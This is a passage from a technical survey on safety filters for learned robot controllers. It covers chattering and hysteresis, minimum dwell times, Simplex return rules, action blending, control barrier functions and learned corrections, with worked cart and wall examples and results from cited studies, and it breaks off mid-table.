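Suppose a vehicle drives along a wall and can move sideways at up to 1 m/s, with a time step of 0.1 s. It can stop its sideways motion at once, so V is its distance y from the wall. The task policy always steers towards the wall at full speed, and the fallback steers away at full speed. The filter uses a state trigger and gives control to the fallback whenever y is below 0.2 m.

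The task policy moves the vehicle from 0.25 m to 0.15 m, and the fallback moves it back to 0.25 m, where the task policy passes the test again. The vehicle keeps alternating between these positions, and the filter switches 10 times a second. An action trigger with the same margin chatters just as fast, between 0.25 and 0.35 m.

The value in this example is exact, so a better critic would not help. In *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) found that their filter also chattered in simulations of a pole balancing on a cart, even though its model of the dynamics was very accurate. Chattering happens because the two policies push in opposite directions near the threshold, which is especially likely if the task policy was trained without the filter.

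Chattering can also make a filter less safe. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that engineers measure a model's error under ordinary inputs, and that rapid input changes can take the machine outside those conditions. The error bound used in the safety guarantee may not hold there. A critic trained in a simulator has a similar weakness if the simulator doesn't reproduce how the motors respond to a command that reverses ten times a second.

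### Hysteresis as a two-state machine

The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, which means using a release threshold r that is higher than the trigger margin m. The filter stores a variable q, which is either "task" or "fallback", and updates it at every step:

- If q is "task" and V(s) < m, change q to "fallback".
- If q is "fallback" and V(s) ≥ r, change q to "task".
- Otherwise, leave q unchanged.

The filter then executes the action of the policy indicated by q, which adds one bit of memory to the controller. Between m and r, the executed action depends on which threshold the system crossed last, as well as on the state and the task policy's proposal. Reconstructing an intervention from a log therefore requires q as well as the state.

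With the trigger at 0.2 m and release at 0.5 m, the fallback takes over at 0.15 m and moves the vehicle to 0.55 m in four steps. The task policy then needs four steps to bring it back.

| Release threshold | Range of y | Switches per second | Mean distance | Time under the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m (no hysteresis) | 0.15–0.25 m | 10 | 0.20 m | half |
| 0.3 m | 0.15–0.35 m | 5 | 0.25 m | half |
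| 0.5 m | 0.15–0.55 m | 2.5 | 0.35 m | half |

Hysteresis makes switching less frequent but the swings wider. It doesn't reduce the share of time the fallback is in control. If the task policy approaches the wall at speed u and the fallback retreats at speed w, that share is u/(u + w), whatever the thresholds are. As long as the task policy keeps steering at the wall, the only way to lower the share is to retreat faster.

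The gap between the thresholds, r − m, also has to be wide enough to absorb errors in the estimate of V. If the estimate can be wrong by up to e in either direction, two readings can differ by as much as 2e while the vehicle holds a constant distance. If r − m is larger than 2e, errors alone can't make the filter switch back and forth. A trigger at 0.2 m and release at 0.5 m therefore tolerate errors of just under 0.15 m.

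de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022), in *Hysteresis-Based RL*, tested hysteresis against measurement noise, but in a different setting. Their system switches between two learned task policies and has no fallback or safety value. In one simulation, a vehicle moving forward at constant speed had to pass an obstacle. The original policy steered left of the obstacle from one side of the centre line and right of it from the other. When the vehicle started on the line, noise in the measured position made the policy keep changing direction, and the vehicle drove straight into the obstacle.

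De Priester and colleagues then trained one policy for each side and extended both regions across the centre line so that they overlapped. They require the overlap to be wider than the expected noise. A stored variable q keeps the current policy in control until the vehicle leaves that policy's region. With the same noise, the vehicle passed the obstacle and reached its target.

If the task policy passes an obstacle on the left and the fallback passes it on the right, switching back and forth between them could cause a crash, even though steering consistently in either direction would be safe. A learned filter might not prevent this collision, though an exact one would.

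### Minimum times and rising values

A *minimum time*, or dwell time, keeps the fallback in control for a fixed period after each takeover, and then the usual test applies. The controller has to store the takeover time. In the wall example, a minimum of 0.4 s produces the same path as release at 0.5 m, because the fallback covers 0.4 m in that time.

The two rules differ when the learned value is unreliable. It may jump from one camera image to the next, and large jumps can cross both thresholds. A minimum time still limits the switching. With 0.4 s under the fallback and at least one step under the task policy, the filter can switch at most four times a second. But a minimum time doesn't ensure that the fallback has restored any margin, so it makes sense to combine it with a release threshold.

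The minimum time in control must apply only to the fallback. *Quenched Amplification and Tail Shaping in Networked Systems with Memory* (2026), a mathematical study of networks with a mitigation mode, combines two thresholds with a minimum time between any two mode changes. In a safety filter, that rule would also delay takeovers by the fallback. Suppose the fallback in the wall example retreats at only 0.5 m/s and the filter has a single threshold at 0.2 m. In 0.4 s, the fallback moves the vehicle from 0.15 to 0.35 m from the wall. If the task policy must then keep control for 0.4 s, it drives the vehicle 0.4 m toward the wall and hits it.

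Another option is to return control only if V has risen for several steps in a row, for instance three. This requires the controller to store the last few values of V. One rising step isn't enough to prevent chattering, because V rises as soon as the fallback acts. With three steps, the fallback in the wall example returns control at 0.45 m. The rule is most useful when V is high but falling, for example because a person is walking towards the vehicle.

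*Stabilization of jump-diffusion stochastic differential equations by hysteresis switching* (2025) proves that, under some hysteresis rules, certain random systems with known dynamics switch only a finite number of times in almost every run and then stay in one mode. A filter that accepts any task policy can't guarantee this. In the wall example, switching continues for as long as the task policy steers at the wall.

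### Return rules in Simplex systems

According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), once the fallback took over in the original Simplex architecture, the task controller stayed off until somebody switched it back on. The paper adds *reverse switching*, an automatic return to the task policy, to a Simplex system whose task policy is a neural network.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) derives safety from the takeover condition alone, provided that the system starts in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe. The builder can therefore choose the rule for returning control to the task policy based on performance, as long as the filter still checks every task action.

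In Phan and colleagues' state machine, the filter doesn't check the first action after control returns to the task policy, so they require the return condition to guarantee that no possible action would trigger a takeover at that step. A filter that combines an action trigger with a release threshold on V also leaves this first action unchecked. The builder must either check it or set r above m by at least the largest one-step drop in V.

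Phan and colleagues propose two return rules. One simulates the task policy for a number of steps and returns control only if no takeover would occur in that time. This rule can return control early to a task policy that is about to move away from danger, but it needs a model of the dynamics. They used it with a 10-step horizon on a simulated insulin pump.

The simpler rule returns control to the task policy only when the system is far enough from the takeover boundary. The paper's general formula sets this threshold using the largest distance to any state that triggers a takeover, but the rule makes sense only with the smallest. The rule was tested on a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, the fallback takes over if the next step would leave less than 0.41 m to the nearest obstacle. The task policy regains control only when every sensor reads at least 0.81 m, which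 leaves room for several steps at full speed.

In 10,000 runs, the fallback took over at least once in 456 and was in control for 70,974 steps in total. That is an average of about 16 s in each of those 456 runs, although the rover can stop in half a second. The fallback spent most of this time finding enough open space to satisfy the return rule. Phan and colleagues report that the exact distance and horizon made little difference in their experiments.

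A long minimum time under the fallback can cancel out the benefit of the task policy. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, built a filter for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. The task policy is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and the fallback is a classical path-following controller limited to 0.5 m/s. They simulated the fallback about 1.2 million times and recorded how long it took to settle on the path. The longest settling time from any state in the accepted region was 12.45 s, which they used as the minimum time.

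They then tested the controllers on a simulated square track with sharp turns:

| Controller | Average speed | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 0.730 m/s | 1.375 m |
| Fallback alone | 0.490 m/s | 0.539 m |
| Both, with the filter | 0.492 m/s | 0.708 m |

The filter kept the robot within its limit, but the robot was hardly faster than with the fallback alone. The fallback covers about 6 m in 12.45 s, and the straight sections of the track were 7.5 to 10 m long. After a takeover at one corner, the robot was therefore close to the next corner before the task policy could act again. On a gently curved track, the filter hardly ever intervened, and the robot kept the task policy's speed.

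Jäger and colleagues suggest an *average* dwell time instead, which allows some quick returns as long as the switches are far enough apart on average. Another option is to return control as soon as the robot has settled, because 12.45 s is the worst case and most recoveries should take less.

### When the fallback keeps control for ever

In the example of the cart driving at a wall, the filter can instead get stuck in control. Suppose it has a state trigger at 1.5 m and takes control when V has fallen to 1.2 m. Full braking leaves V constant, so the cart stops 1.2 m from the wall with V still at 1.2 m, below the trigger. The filter never releases the cart, even if the task policy would now creep forward safely.

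None of the three rules above helps. The cart can't reverse, so V can never rise. That means V can't reach a higher release threshold or meet a requirement that it has been rising. A minimum time runs out, but the cart still fails the ordinary test.

An action trigger does release the cart. Its margin is only 0.285 m, because it doesn't need the 1.215 m that a state trigger allows for one control step at 8 m/s. From a standstill, one step of full throttle moves the cart 1 cm and lowers V by 1.5 cm. Q is therefore 1.185 m, which is above the margin, so the filter allows the throttle. A state trigger can do much the same if its margin shrinks as the cart slows down.

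A vehicle that can move away from danger may still get stuck, because moving away doesn't raise its safety value. Q can't exceed the present l(s), so for the vehicle 0.15 m from the wall, standing still and moving away both have a Q of 0.15 m. If a fallback is trained only to maximize Q, small errors in the network determine which action it takes. If it stands still, a state trigger at 0.2 m never releases the vehicle. The same tie occurs with the discounted target.

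Choosing the action with the largest V(s′) instead breaks the tie in favour of moving away. Li's thesis defines the ideal fallback this way. A builder can also give the fallback a target state. In *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), the recovery policy steers a legged robot back towards upright standing, though 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall in their simulations of the four-legged Ant robot.

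Feng and colleagues count a humanoid as recovered when the speeds of its torso and joints are within set limits and its torso is close to its normal height. A filter could use the same conditions to decide when to return control. Feng and colleagues also note that an agile recovery policy may let the robot collapse briefly before it gets up, so a rule based on a steadily rising value could be a poor fit for such a robot.

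Phan and colleagues' rover has the most explicit procedure for leaving the fallback. The fallback brakes to a stop, picks a random safe direction, turns and drives that way until the return condition holds. If the rover comes too close to another obstacle first, the fallback starts again.

Hysteresis can cause a deadlock if the system can't reach the release threshold. In a corridor 0.8 m wide, a vehicle treated as a point is never more than 0.4 m from the nearer wall. If the release threshold is 0.5 m, one takeover leaves the fallback in control until the vehicle exits the corridor, and a fallback that only avoids walls may never steer it out. The builder therefore has to check that the fallback can reach the release threshold wherever a takeover may happen, or lower the threshold in narrow places.

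### What hysteresis costs

With hysteresis, the filter overrides some actions that the exact rule would allow. Suppose the task policy in the wall example moves the vehicle to 0.15 m by mistake and would then hold the vehicle at whatever distance it has when the filter returns control. With a single threshold at 0.2 m, the filter overrides one action and the vehicle stays at 0.25 m. If the filter instead keeps control until the vehicle reaches 0.5 m, it overrides four actions and the vehicle ends up at 0.55 m. The last three overrides are unnecessary, so the filter is no longer least restrictive.

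A release threshold also doesn't correct a wrong value estimate. If the wall is 0.2 m closer than the filter estimates, the vehicle hits it on the first approach with either filter, because the fallback takes over too late. Hysteresis helps only if the errors vary from one approach to the next. With hysteresis, the vehicle comes within 0.15 m of the wall 1.25 times a second instead of five, so it has fewer chances to encounter a bad estimate.

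Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reduced chattering without hysteresis. Their filter uses a known model of the dynamics rather than a learned value function. A standard filter of this kind makes the smallest correction to the current action that still leaves a safe plan. Their version simulates the task policy several steps ahead and minimizes the weighted sum of the corrections over those steps, so it starts correcting earlier and more gently.

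They tested it on a Crazyflie drone that had to follow a path extending 0.75 m beyond the drone's permitted range on each side. The table gives averages over five flights of 497 steps each.

| | Looking one step ahead | Looking ten steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the oscillation near the limit | 16.3 cm | 3.6 cm |
| Overall rate of change of the commands | 30.26 | 6.18 |
| Largest correction | 0.46 m | 0.30 m |
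| Steps with a correction | 76 | 194 |

Both measures of chattering fell by more than a factor of four, but the filter corrected the drone 2.5 times as often. In the pole-balancing simulations, looking ten steps ahead also took about 60% more computing time. The method needs to run the task policy in simulation, so it doesn't work with a human pilot.

Few studies test release rules in filters with learned values. Sue and colleagues, Li, and Daneshmand and colleagues each use a single boundary for both takeover and return, as does the Simplex baseline in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). None compares this with a higher release threshold. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports that hard switching on a learned value causes jitter, but avoids it by choosing a safe action close to the task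 action, a method related to blending. For now, a builder has to set the gap between the takeover and release thresholds by measuring how much the learned value fluctuates and how much margin the fallback can restore.

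## Blending the two actions instead of switching

Hysteresis makes a filter switch less often, but each switch still changes the action abruptly. When the cart's filter overrides full throttle, the acceleration changes from +2 to −4 m/s² within one time step. Researchers use "smooth" to describe three quite different alternatives. One is to execute a weighted average of the task action and the fallback action. Another is to execute the action closest to the task action among those that keep the safety value from falling too fast. The third is to train a network that adds a correction to the task action at every step. These methods fail in different ways, and most of them sometimes change actions that were safe.

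### Averaging the task and fallback actions

AutoSafe, the method of Cao and colleagues, executes

a = (1 − λ) × a_task + λ × a_fallback.

The weight λ depends on m, the remaining safety margin on a scale from 1 (clearly safe) to 0 (the boundary at which the fallback must take over):

λ = (exp(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (exp(p) − 1).

At m = 1 the task policy has full control, and at m = 0 the fallback does. The sharpness p sets how control shifts between these extremes. At m = 0.5, λ is 0.38 for p = 1 and 0.08 for p = 5, so a large p leaves the task policy with most of the control until the margin m is close to 0. A small network sets p for each state, and AutoSafe trains it together with the task policy.

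For the cart, let m = V/4, so that a safety value of 4 m counts as clearly safe. The cart is moving at 8 m/s with V = 2 m, and the task policy outputs full throttle. With p = 1, the average is −0.27 m/s², so the cart brakes slightly. With p = 5, the average is +1.54 m/s², which is close to full throttle.

The weight depends only on the state, so the filter changes harmless actions as much as dangerous ones. If the task policy coasts in the same situation, V falls by only 0.8 m in the next step. The exact filter would allow coasting, but the average with p = 1 still brakes at 1.5 m/s².

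A sharp average can also react too late. With p = 5 and full throttle at every step, V falls from 2 m to 0.88 m and then to 0.06 m. λ is then 0.93, so the cart brakes at 3.6 m/s² instead of 4, V drops below zero, and the cart ends up 2.6 cm inside the wall. Cao and colleagues allow for this by placing m = 0 some way inside the region from which their fallback can recover. When m reaches 0, a hard trigger sets λ to 1.

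That trigger is useful only if the fallback can keep the system safe. AutoSafe's fallback multiplies the state by a fixed matrix instead of using a learned policy. Cao and colleagues use a model of the dynamics to compute both the matrix and a region in which this rule provably keeps the system safe. AutoSafe had no safety violations while training on four simulated tasks, but the proof no longer holds if a builder substitutes a learned fallback, so the builder has to test whether the new fallback can recover from m = 0.

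Cao and colleagues also derive a weight that does depend on the proposed action. Leaving out the randomness of the task policy, it is

λ = shortfall / (shortfall + surplus),

where the shortfall is how far the task action falls below the safety limit and the surplus is how far the fallback action lies above it. If the task action is safe, λ is 0. In the original cart example, at 8.2 m/s and V = 0.785 m, full throttle has a Q of −0.46 m and full braking has a Q of 0.785 m. The weight is therefore 0.46/1.245 = 0.37, and the cart brakes at 0.22 m/s², just enough to stay in the safe set for that step.

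This formula assumes that safety changes linearly between the two actions. It also needs an estimate of how much the task policy's random actions vary in safety, which Cao and colleagues consider unreliable during learning. AutoSafe therefore uses the formula only as a guide to the shape of λ.

### Two safe actions can average to a crash

Suppose a vehicle is driving straight at a post. Steering ranges from −1 (hard left) to +1 (hard right), and the vehicle misses the post if it steers at least 0.4 to either side. The task policy steers hard left and the fallback steers hard right. Either action is safe, but their equal-weight average is 0, which takes the vehicle straight into the post. Any fallback weight between 0.3 and 0.7 steers too little to miss it. If that weight rises gradually as the vehicle approaches, the filter will make the vehicle hit a post that the task policy alone would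 have avoided.

The average of two safe actions is always safe if the safe actions form a *convex* set, which contains every point on a straight line between any two of its members. The cart's safe accelerations form a convex set because they range from full braking up to some limit, but the safe steering angles around the post do not because they have a gap in the middle.

Cao and colleagues assume that the set of all actions the machine can execute is convex. This ensures that the average of two valid motor commands is also valid, but not that it is safe.

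For many machines, the safe actions form a convex set in most states. If the action enters the equations of motion linearly and V has a well-defined slope, the condition that V must not fall is also linear in the action, so the safe actions lie on one side of a flat boundary. The exceptions are states where V has a kink. Borquez and colleagues show one for a small wheeled robot heading straight for an obstacle. At the last safe moment, a hard left turn and a hard right turn are equally good, and the slope of V with respect to heading doesn't exist.

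They solved this by using the slope from only one side, which commits the robot to one direction. A neural network also removed the kink because its output is smooth. In their example, the network's unsafe region contained the exact unsafe region, so smoothing made the filter slightly more cautious. A critic trained by reinforcement learning also smooths such kinks, but its errors are not guaranteed to be on the cautious side.

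### Limiting how fast the safety value falls

The second method looks for an action instead of mixing two. At each step, the filter executes the action closest to a_task that satisfies

Q(s, a) ≥ (1 − k) × V(s),

where k is the largest share of the safety value that the system may lose in one step. Control engineers call a value function used in this way a *control barrier function*.

If the value is exact, this filter is safe for any k between 0 and 1. The safest action satisfies the condition because its Q equals V, so the filter always has an action to choose. Whatever action it chooses, the next value is at least (1 − k) × V, so the value can shrink towards zero but never becomes negative.

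For the cart at 8 m/s with V = 2 m, full throttle has a Q of 0.785 m. Hard switching allows it because Q is positive. With k = 20%, Q must be at least 1.6 m, so V may fall by at most 0.4 m. V falls by (1 + a/4) × d, where d, the distance covered in the step, is about 0.8 m. So 1 + a/4 can be at most about 0.5, which requires braking at about 2 m/s² or more.

The table shows the acceleration, in m/s², that each filter applies if the task policy keeps outputting full throttle. The average uses p = 1.

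| Time (s) | Hard switching | Weighted average | Limited fall, k = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | +2.00 | −0.27 | −1.98 |
| 0.1 | −4.00 | −1.45 | −2.33 |
| 0.2 | −4.00 | −2.38 | −2.62 |
| 0.3 | −4.00 | −3.02 | −2.86 |
| 0.4 | −4.00 | −3.42 | −3.05 |

Limiting the fall gives the most even braking, but the filter has to start earlier. At 8 m/s, the exact filter allows full throttle until the cart is 9.2 m from the wall, while the 20% limit starts restricting it at 14.1 m. The exact filter allows coasting until 8.8 m, and the 20% limit until 12 m. In each case, any override between the two distances is unnecessary.

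At low speed, the limit restricts the cart much less. From a standstill, one step of full throttle lowers V by 1.5 cm, so the filter allows it until the cart is 7.5 cm from the wall. A fixed trigger margin large enough for 8 m/s would stop the cart metres from the wall.

The effect of k depends on the control rate. At 10 steps per second, a loss of 20% per step leaves 80% of V after 0.1 s. At 50 steps per second, the same k leaves 33% over the same 0.1 s. A faster control loop therefore needs a smaller k to keep the same behaviour.

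### The three filters of Borquez and colleagues

Borquez and colleagues formulate the limit in continuous time, which removes the dependence on the control rate, and compare it with two filters that act only at the boundary of the safe set:

- The *least restrictive* filter is hard switching, triggered when V reaches zero.
- The *smooth least restrictive* filter also waits until V reaches zero. It then executes the action closest to the task action that keeps V from falling further.
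- The *smooth blending* filter is active all the time. It executes the closest action for which V falls no faster than r × V per second, where r is a rate that the builder chooses.

Raising r lets V fall quickly until it is almost zero, so the blending filter behaves more like the smooth least restrictive one. When r is near zero, V can hardly fall at all, and the filter behaves much like the fallback. Borquez and colleagues prove that the filter is safe for any r ≥ 0 if V is exact and differentiable everywhere. The builder can change r during operation without recomputing V.

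For the cart, the smooth least restrictive filter offers no improvement over switching in continuous time, because the cart has a single control and only full braking keeps V from falling once it reaches zero. The filter can help when a machine has several controls, because different combinations may keep V constant and one of them may be close to the task action.

Borquez and colleagues compared the filters in their rocket and blimp simulations. The table gives safety results for the blimp, and cost, computation and jerk (how abruptly the control changes) for the rocket.

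| Filter | Safety | Task cost | Computation per step | Jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | Cut slightly into obstacles | Highest of the three | Lowest | High |
| Smooth least restrictive | Cut slightly into obstacles | Middle | Higher, but only near the boundary | Lower |
| Smooth blending | Kept clear throughout | Lowest with a suitable r | Highest, with a search at every step | Lower |

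Both filters that wait for V = 0 switched slightly late and so cut into the obstacles. Smooth blending leaves more room, so it tolerates a short delay. The comparison shows individual trajectories, so it is better evidence of how the filters rank than of how much they differ.

A stricter limit doesn't always produce smoother motion or a lower total cost. With r = 4 per second, the blimp passed fairly close to the obstacles on its way to the goal. With r = 0.75, it took a winding, inefficient route because the filter kept pushing it away from the obstacles. At ten steps per second, these rates would correspond to k of about 33% and 7%. The rocket's total cost fell as r rose to about 1, then increased slightly.

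A real Turtlebot showed the same pattern. Hard switching made it turn as sharply as possible whenever the filter took over. Smooth blending with r = 0.5 kept the robot farthest from the obstacles, but used more control energy and produced more jerk than r = 2. Borquez and colleagues recommend smooth blending with a high r. When computing time is short, they recommend the smooth least restrictive filter as a close second.

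### Limiting the fall with a learned critic alone

The filters of Borquez and colleagues need the equations of motion to calculate how an action changes V, but a filter with a safety critic does not. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) uses such a critic in a *human-centered safety filter* for a racing simulator whose physics it treats as unknown. The human driver takes the place of the task policy. Thirty times a second, the filter finds the steering, throttle and brake commands closest to the driver's that satisfy the limit on Q.

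In a study on a simulated Silverstone circuit, 83 drivers were split into three groups that drove with no filter, with hard switching or with the human-centered filter. Both filters used the same critic. Compared with no filter, the human-centered filter improved safety and satisfaction without reducing the drivers' control or comfort. Compared with hard switching, it improved control, comfort and satisfaction and was at least as safe.

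Smoothness may not explain the whole difference, because the triggers also differ. The hard-switching filter of Oh and colleagues uses a state trigger, whereas the human-centered filter also checks the driver's command. A hard switch with an action trigger would have been a closer comparison.

A neural critic can only score actions one by one, so finding the closest acceptable action takes some computation. *Deep QP Safety Filter* (Kim and Kim, 2026) avoids scoring many candidates by training one network to estimate V and another to estimate how V's rate of change depends on the action. If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, the limit on the action is linear too, and a standard solver finds the closest action directly. The method needs no other knowledge of the equations.

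With learned networks, the search for an acceptable action can fail, although in the exact theory it always succeeds. Kim and Kim counted such failures across a million filtering steps after training. They found none for a double integrator or for one- and two-link pendulums, but for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the solver found no acceptable action in 0.23% of steps. When this happens, the filter executes the action that raises V fastest according to the network.

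Limiting the fall also demands more of the critic than hard switching does. Hard switching only requires the critic to distinguish safe task actions from unsafe ones, but a filter that searches for the closest acceptable action needs reliable values for all the actions between the task action and the fallback action. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) identifies two reasons why critics trained on camera images often don't provide them.

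The first is the failure label. A classifier trained on yes-or-no labels can make l, and therefore V, close to +1 throughout the safe set. Every action then has a Q close to +1 or −1. With k = 20%, the condition Q ≥ 0.8 × V allows the same actions as Q ≥ 0, so the filter intervenes only at the last moment, as a hard switch does.

Nakamura and colleagues therefore train the classifier with a slope penalty, as Tabbara and colleagues did for their humanoid. They prove that the steepness of V is at most a constant times the steepness of l. The proof requires γ × L to be less than 1, where γ is the discount factor and L is the largest factor by which the distance between two nearby states can grow in one step. With γ = 0.99, the distance can grow by at most about 1% per step, a limit that many unstable machines exceed. The bound also shows only that a gradual l is sufficient for a gradual V under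 these conditions, not that it is necessary.

The second reason is the training data. A critic usually learns from actions that the fallback takes, and a fallback that avoids spilling a bag's contents may never grasp the bag. The data then includes few of the actions that the task policy will propose. Nakamura and colleagues also train the critic on data from the task policy.

With both changes, interventions were 45% smoother in simulation. In a hardware test, a robot arm had to pick up an open bag without spilling it, using only camera images. It succeeded safely in 80% of trials, compared with 38% with hard switching, which prevented spills but often kept the arm from lifting the bag. However, the filter's critic depends on data from one task policy, so it may need retraining for a different one.

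*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* uses a simpler search that restricts the task policy less. The filter passes the task action if its Q is above a small margin. Otherwise, it samples several actions from the fallback and several random variations of the task action, and executes the one closest to the task action whose Q is above the margin. Choosing the closest action worked better overall than executing the first action sampled from the fallback. The condition is the same for every action and doesn't depend on V, so this is the smooth least restrictive idea with a margin, applied to a learned critic.

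Unlike hard switching, the search can choose a replacement action that passes only because the critic overestimates it. Some such actions will appear among many samples, and the closest passing action is often near the limit. If the critic can overestimate Q by as much as e, the filter should require a Q of at least e for replacements as well as for the task action.

### A learned correction on a robot hand

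The third method does not use a safety value when the robot runs. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* tests it on a robot hand with 16 motors. The task policy must use the fingers to move an object through a series of requested positions and orientations, with gravity pulling in any direction. Failure means dropping the object, defined as the object being more than 0.3 m from the hand.

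A separate network receives the joint positions, the object's pose and the task action, and outputs a correction δ with one number per motor. The hand executes a_task + δ, clipped to the allowed range. The network doesn't know which position the task policy is trying to reach. It learns by reinforcement learning with the reward

1 / (1 + w × c²)

for every step until the object falls, where c is the root-mean-square size of the correction as a share of the action limit. An uncorrected step earns 1. With w = 0.5, a correction of 10% lowers the reward for that step by only 0.5%, while a drop costs all future reward. The network therefore learns to make corrections where they delay a drop and to keep them small elsewhere.

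This reward is always positive so that the network doesn't gain by failing early. ResSafe, the earlier method this one builds on, subtracts a penalty that can outweigh the reward for staying safe. A network could then do best by dropping the object quickly to avoid further penalties, so ResSafe adds a large penalty for failing.

The network takes the weight w as an input, and w varies between 0 and 2 during training, so a user can later make the filter more or less cautious without retraining. Training the correction takes about four hours, compared with 28 hours or more for a new task policy. The experiments on the real hand used w = 0.5.

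They ran 50 goals in a row for each of four objects in each of six hand orientations, with ten seconds per goal. In one set of runs, motion-capture cameras around the robot measured the object's pose. In the other, the policy had only a depth camera on the wrist. A goal counted as reached if the object came within 2 cm and 0.4 radians (about 23°) of it. The table gives the number of goals reached out of 300, first without the filter and then with it.

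| Object | Goals, motion capture | Drops, motion capture | Goals, wrist camera | Drops, wrist camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightbulb | 297 → 292 | 2 → 0 | 284 → 278 | 3 → 0 |
| Rubber duck | 291 → 262 | 7 → 2 | 264 → 233 | 12 → 2 |
| Knife | 288 → 281 | 4 → 1 | 163 → 146 | 22 → 4 |
| Wineglass | 266 → 263 | 3 → 1 | 151 → 143 | 51 → 40 |

With motion capture, drops fell from 16 to 4 in 1,200 goals, while the share of goals reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5%. That is 44 fewer goals reached, 29 of them with the rubber duck. Success at precise placement, within 1 cm and 0.2 radians, fell more, from 75.6% to 67.2%. The hand reached an average of 43 goals before its first drop or the end of the run, up from 32.

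With the wrist camera, the filter reduced drops from 88 to 46. Most of the remaining drops involved the wineglass, whose pose the camera-based policy estimated much less accurately on the real robot than in simulation. When the wineglass is excluded, the filter reduced drops from 37 to 6.

The correction was compared with hard switching and the human-centered filter only in simulation and only for the rubber duck. Each result covers 1,024 simulated hands with 50 goals each. The table includes two settings of the human-centered filter, one that allows the safety value to fall by 10% per step and one that allows 5%.

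| Filter | Goals reached | Goals with a drop | Average time to first drop or end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 9.1% | 154 s |
| Learned correction, w = 0.5 | 91.3% | 4.5% | 266 s |
| Human-centered, 10% per step | 87.4% | 6.6% | 185 s |
| Human-centered, 5% per step | 82.0% | 4.8% | 230 s |
| Hard switching | 79.3% | 8.2% | 154 s |

Hard switching prevented only about one drop in ten and lowered the success rate by almost 13 percentage points. The researchers suggest that drops are hard to predict because an object in a seemingly stable grip can slip after a barely visible finger movement. A filter with a critic has to detect the dangerous action beforehand, while the correction can improve the grip a little at every step.

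This comparison probably overstates the advantage of the correction. The researchers trained it three times for each object and kept the run that reached the most goals. Elsewhere they report that three training runs for the duck averaged 80.4% of goals at w = 0.5, close to the result for hard switching. The methods also used different learning algorithms, so the difference may not come from blending alone. On the real hand, the correction reduced the number of goals reached more for the duck than for any other object, and the ranking might differ for the others.

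The correction is always active, even when there is nothing to prevent. In a lightbulb-spinning test, no run ended in a drop with or without the filter, but the filter reduced the average from 1.24 to 0.74 turns per goal with the palm up and from 0.63 to 0.36 with the palm down. When most goals were outside the training range, successes per object ranged from 28 to 42 out of 50 without the filter and from 19 to 39 with it. The wineglass fell twice both with and without the filter.

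Results were mixed in other unfamiliar conditions. When the arm swung the hand around, the hand kept hold of the object in 38 of 40 trials with the filter and 32 of 40 without. But in 3 of 10 trials with a lightbulb held high above the palm, the filter kept hold of the bulb and stopped it from turning. In tasks that involved picking up an object, a milder filter with w = 1.5 lowered success from 7 to 3 out of 10 for the duck, 7 to 6 out of 10 for the wineglass, and 4 to 3 out of 5 for screwing in a lightbulb. The researchers couldn't say why, though these tasks were very different from anything in training.

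The correction added only 0.6 milliseconds per step with motion capture and 1.7 with the camera, and it needs no search over actions. But each correction network works for only one object and one task policy. It also produces no number that a builder could compare with the fallback's measured performance, so tests on the complete system are the only evidence that it is safe.

### Which methods remain least restrictive

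"Least restrictive" doesn't specify what replaces an unsafe action, so a builder can choose a gentler replacement and keep the filter least restrictive. With an exact value, the smooth least restrictive filter has this property, and so does any search that starts only when Q(s, a_task) is negative and then picks the closest action with a Q of at least 0. Averaging the two actions also preserves the property if the fallback action gets zero weight whenever the task action is safe, but the filter must check the averaged action before executing it.

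The other methods give up the least-restrictive property for smoothness. AutoSafe changes the task action in every state that isn't clearly safe. Limiting the fall in the safety margin with k below 100% overrides safe actions that would use up the margin too quickly. The learned correction may change any action and, unlike the limit on the margin's fall, has no proof of safety even under ideal conditions.

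The disadvantage of blending is smaller with a learned critic, because hard switching then needs a trigger margin and so already overrides some safe actions. A limit on the fall also makes the filter act earlier, which reduces the harm from errors in the critic. With the critic from the simulator with 5 m/s² brakes, a cart coasting at 8 m/s hit the wall at 2.5 to 3.6 m/s under hard switching, and at about 1.6 m/s with a limit of 20% per step.

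Nakamura and colleagues combine the limit with a margin ε by subtracting it from both sides:

Q(s, a) − ε ≥ (1 − k) × (V(s) − ε).

Here ε is 1.6 m, which is the critic's overestimate at 8 m/s, and the cart brakes fully whenever no action satisfies the condition. With these settings, the cart stops before the wall from any speed up to 8 m/s, as long as it starts with a learned value of at least ε.

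## Training the task policy behind the filter

The filters described so far have to work with whatever task policy the builder already has. If that policy is also trained with reinforcement learning, the builder can either train it alone and add the filter at deployment, or run the filter during training so that the policy learns what happens when the filter overrides it.

### Adding the filter only at deployment

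Suppose a delivery robot can reach its goal in 10 s through a gap between two shelves, or in 16 s by going around them. When it trained without a filter, it made it through the gap often enough for the policy to settle on that route. At deployment, the filter stops the robot from entering the gap. The policy is no longer learning, so it keeps steering toward the gap and the robot never reaches its goal. A policy trained behind the filter would have learned to go around. Sue and colleagues warn that their filter could cause such deadlocks because its safety policy ignores the task.

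*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) measured the loss on a simulated Crazyflie drone. The drone had to fly a figure-eight that extended slightly beyond its permitted area, and perfect tracking would have scored 250. The filter used a model of the dynamics, so errors in a learned value did not affect the results.

| How the policy was trained | Score with filter | Score without filter | Rate of change of commands, with filter |
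|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
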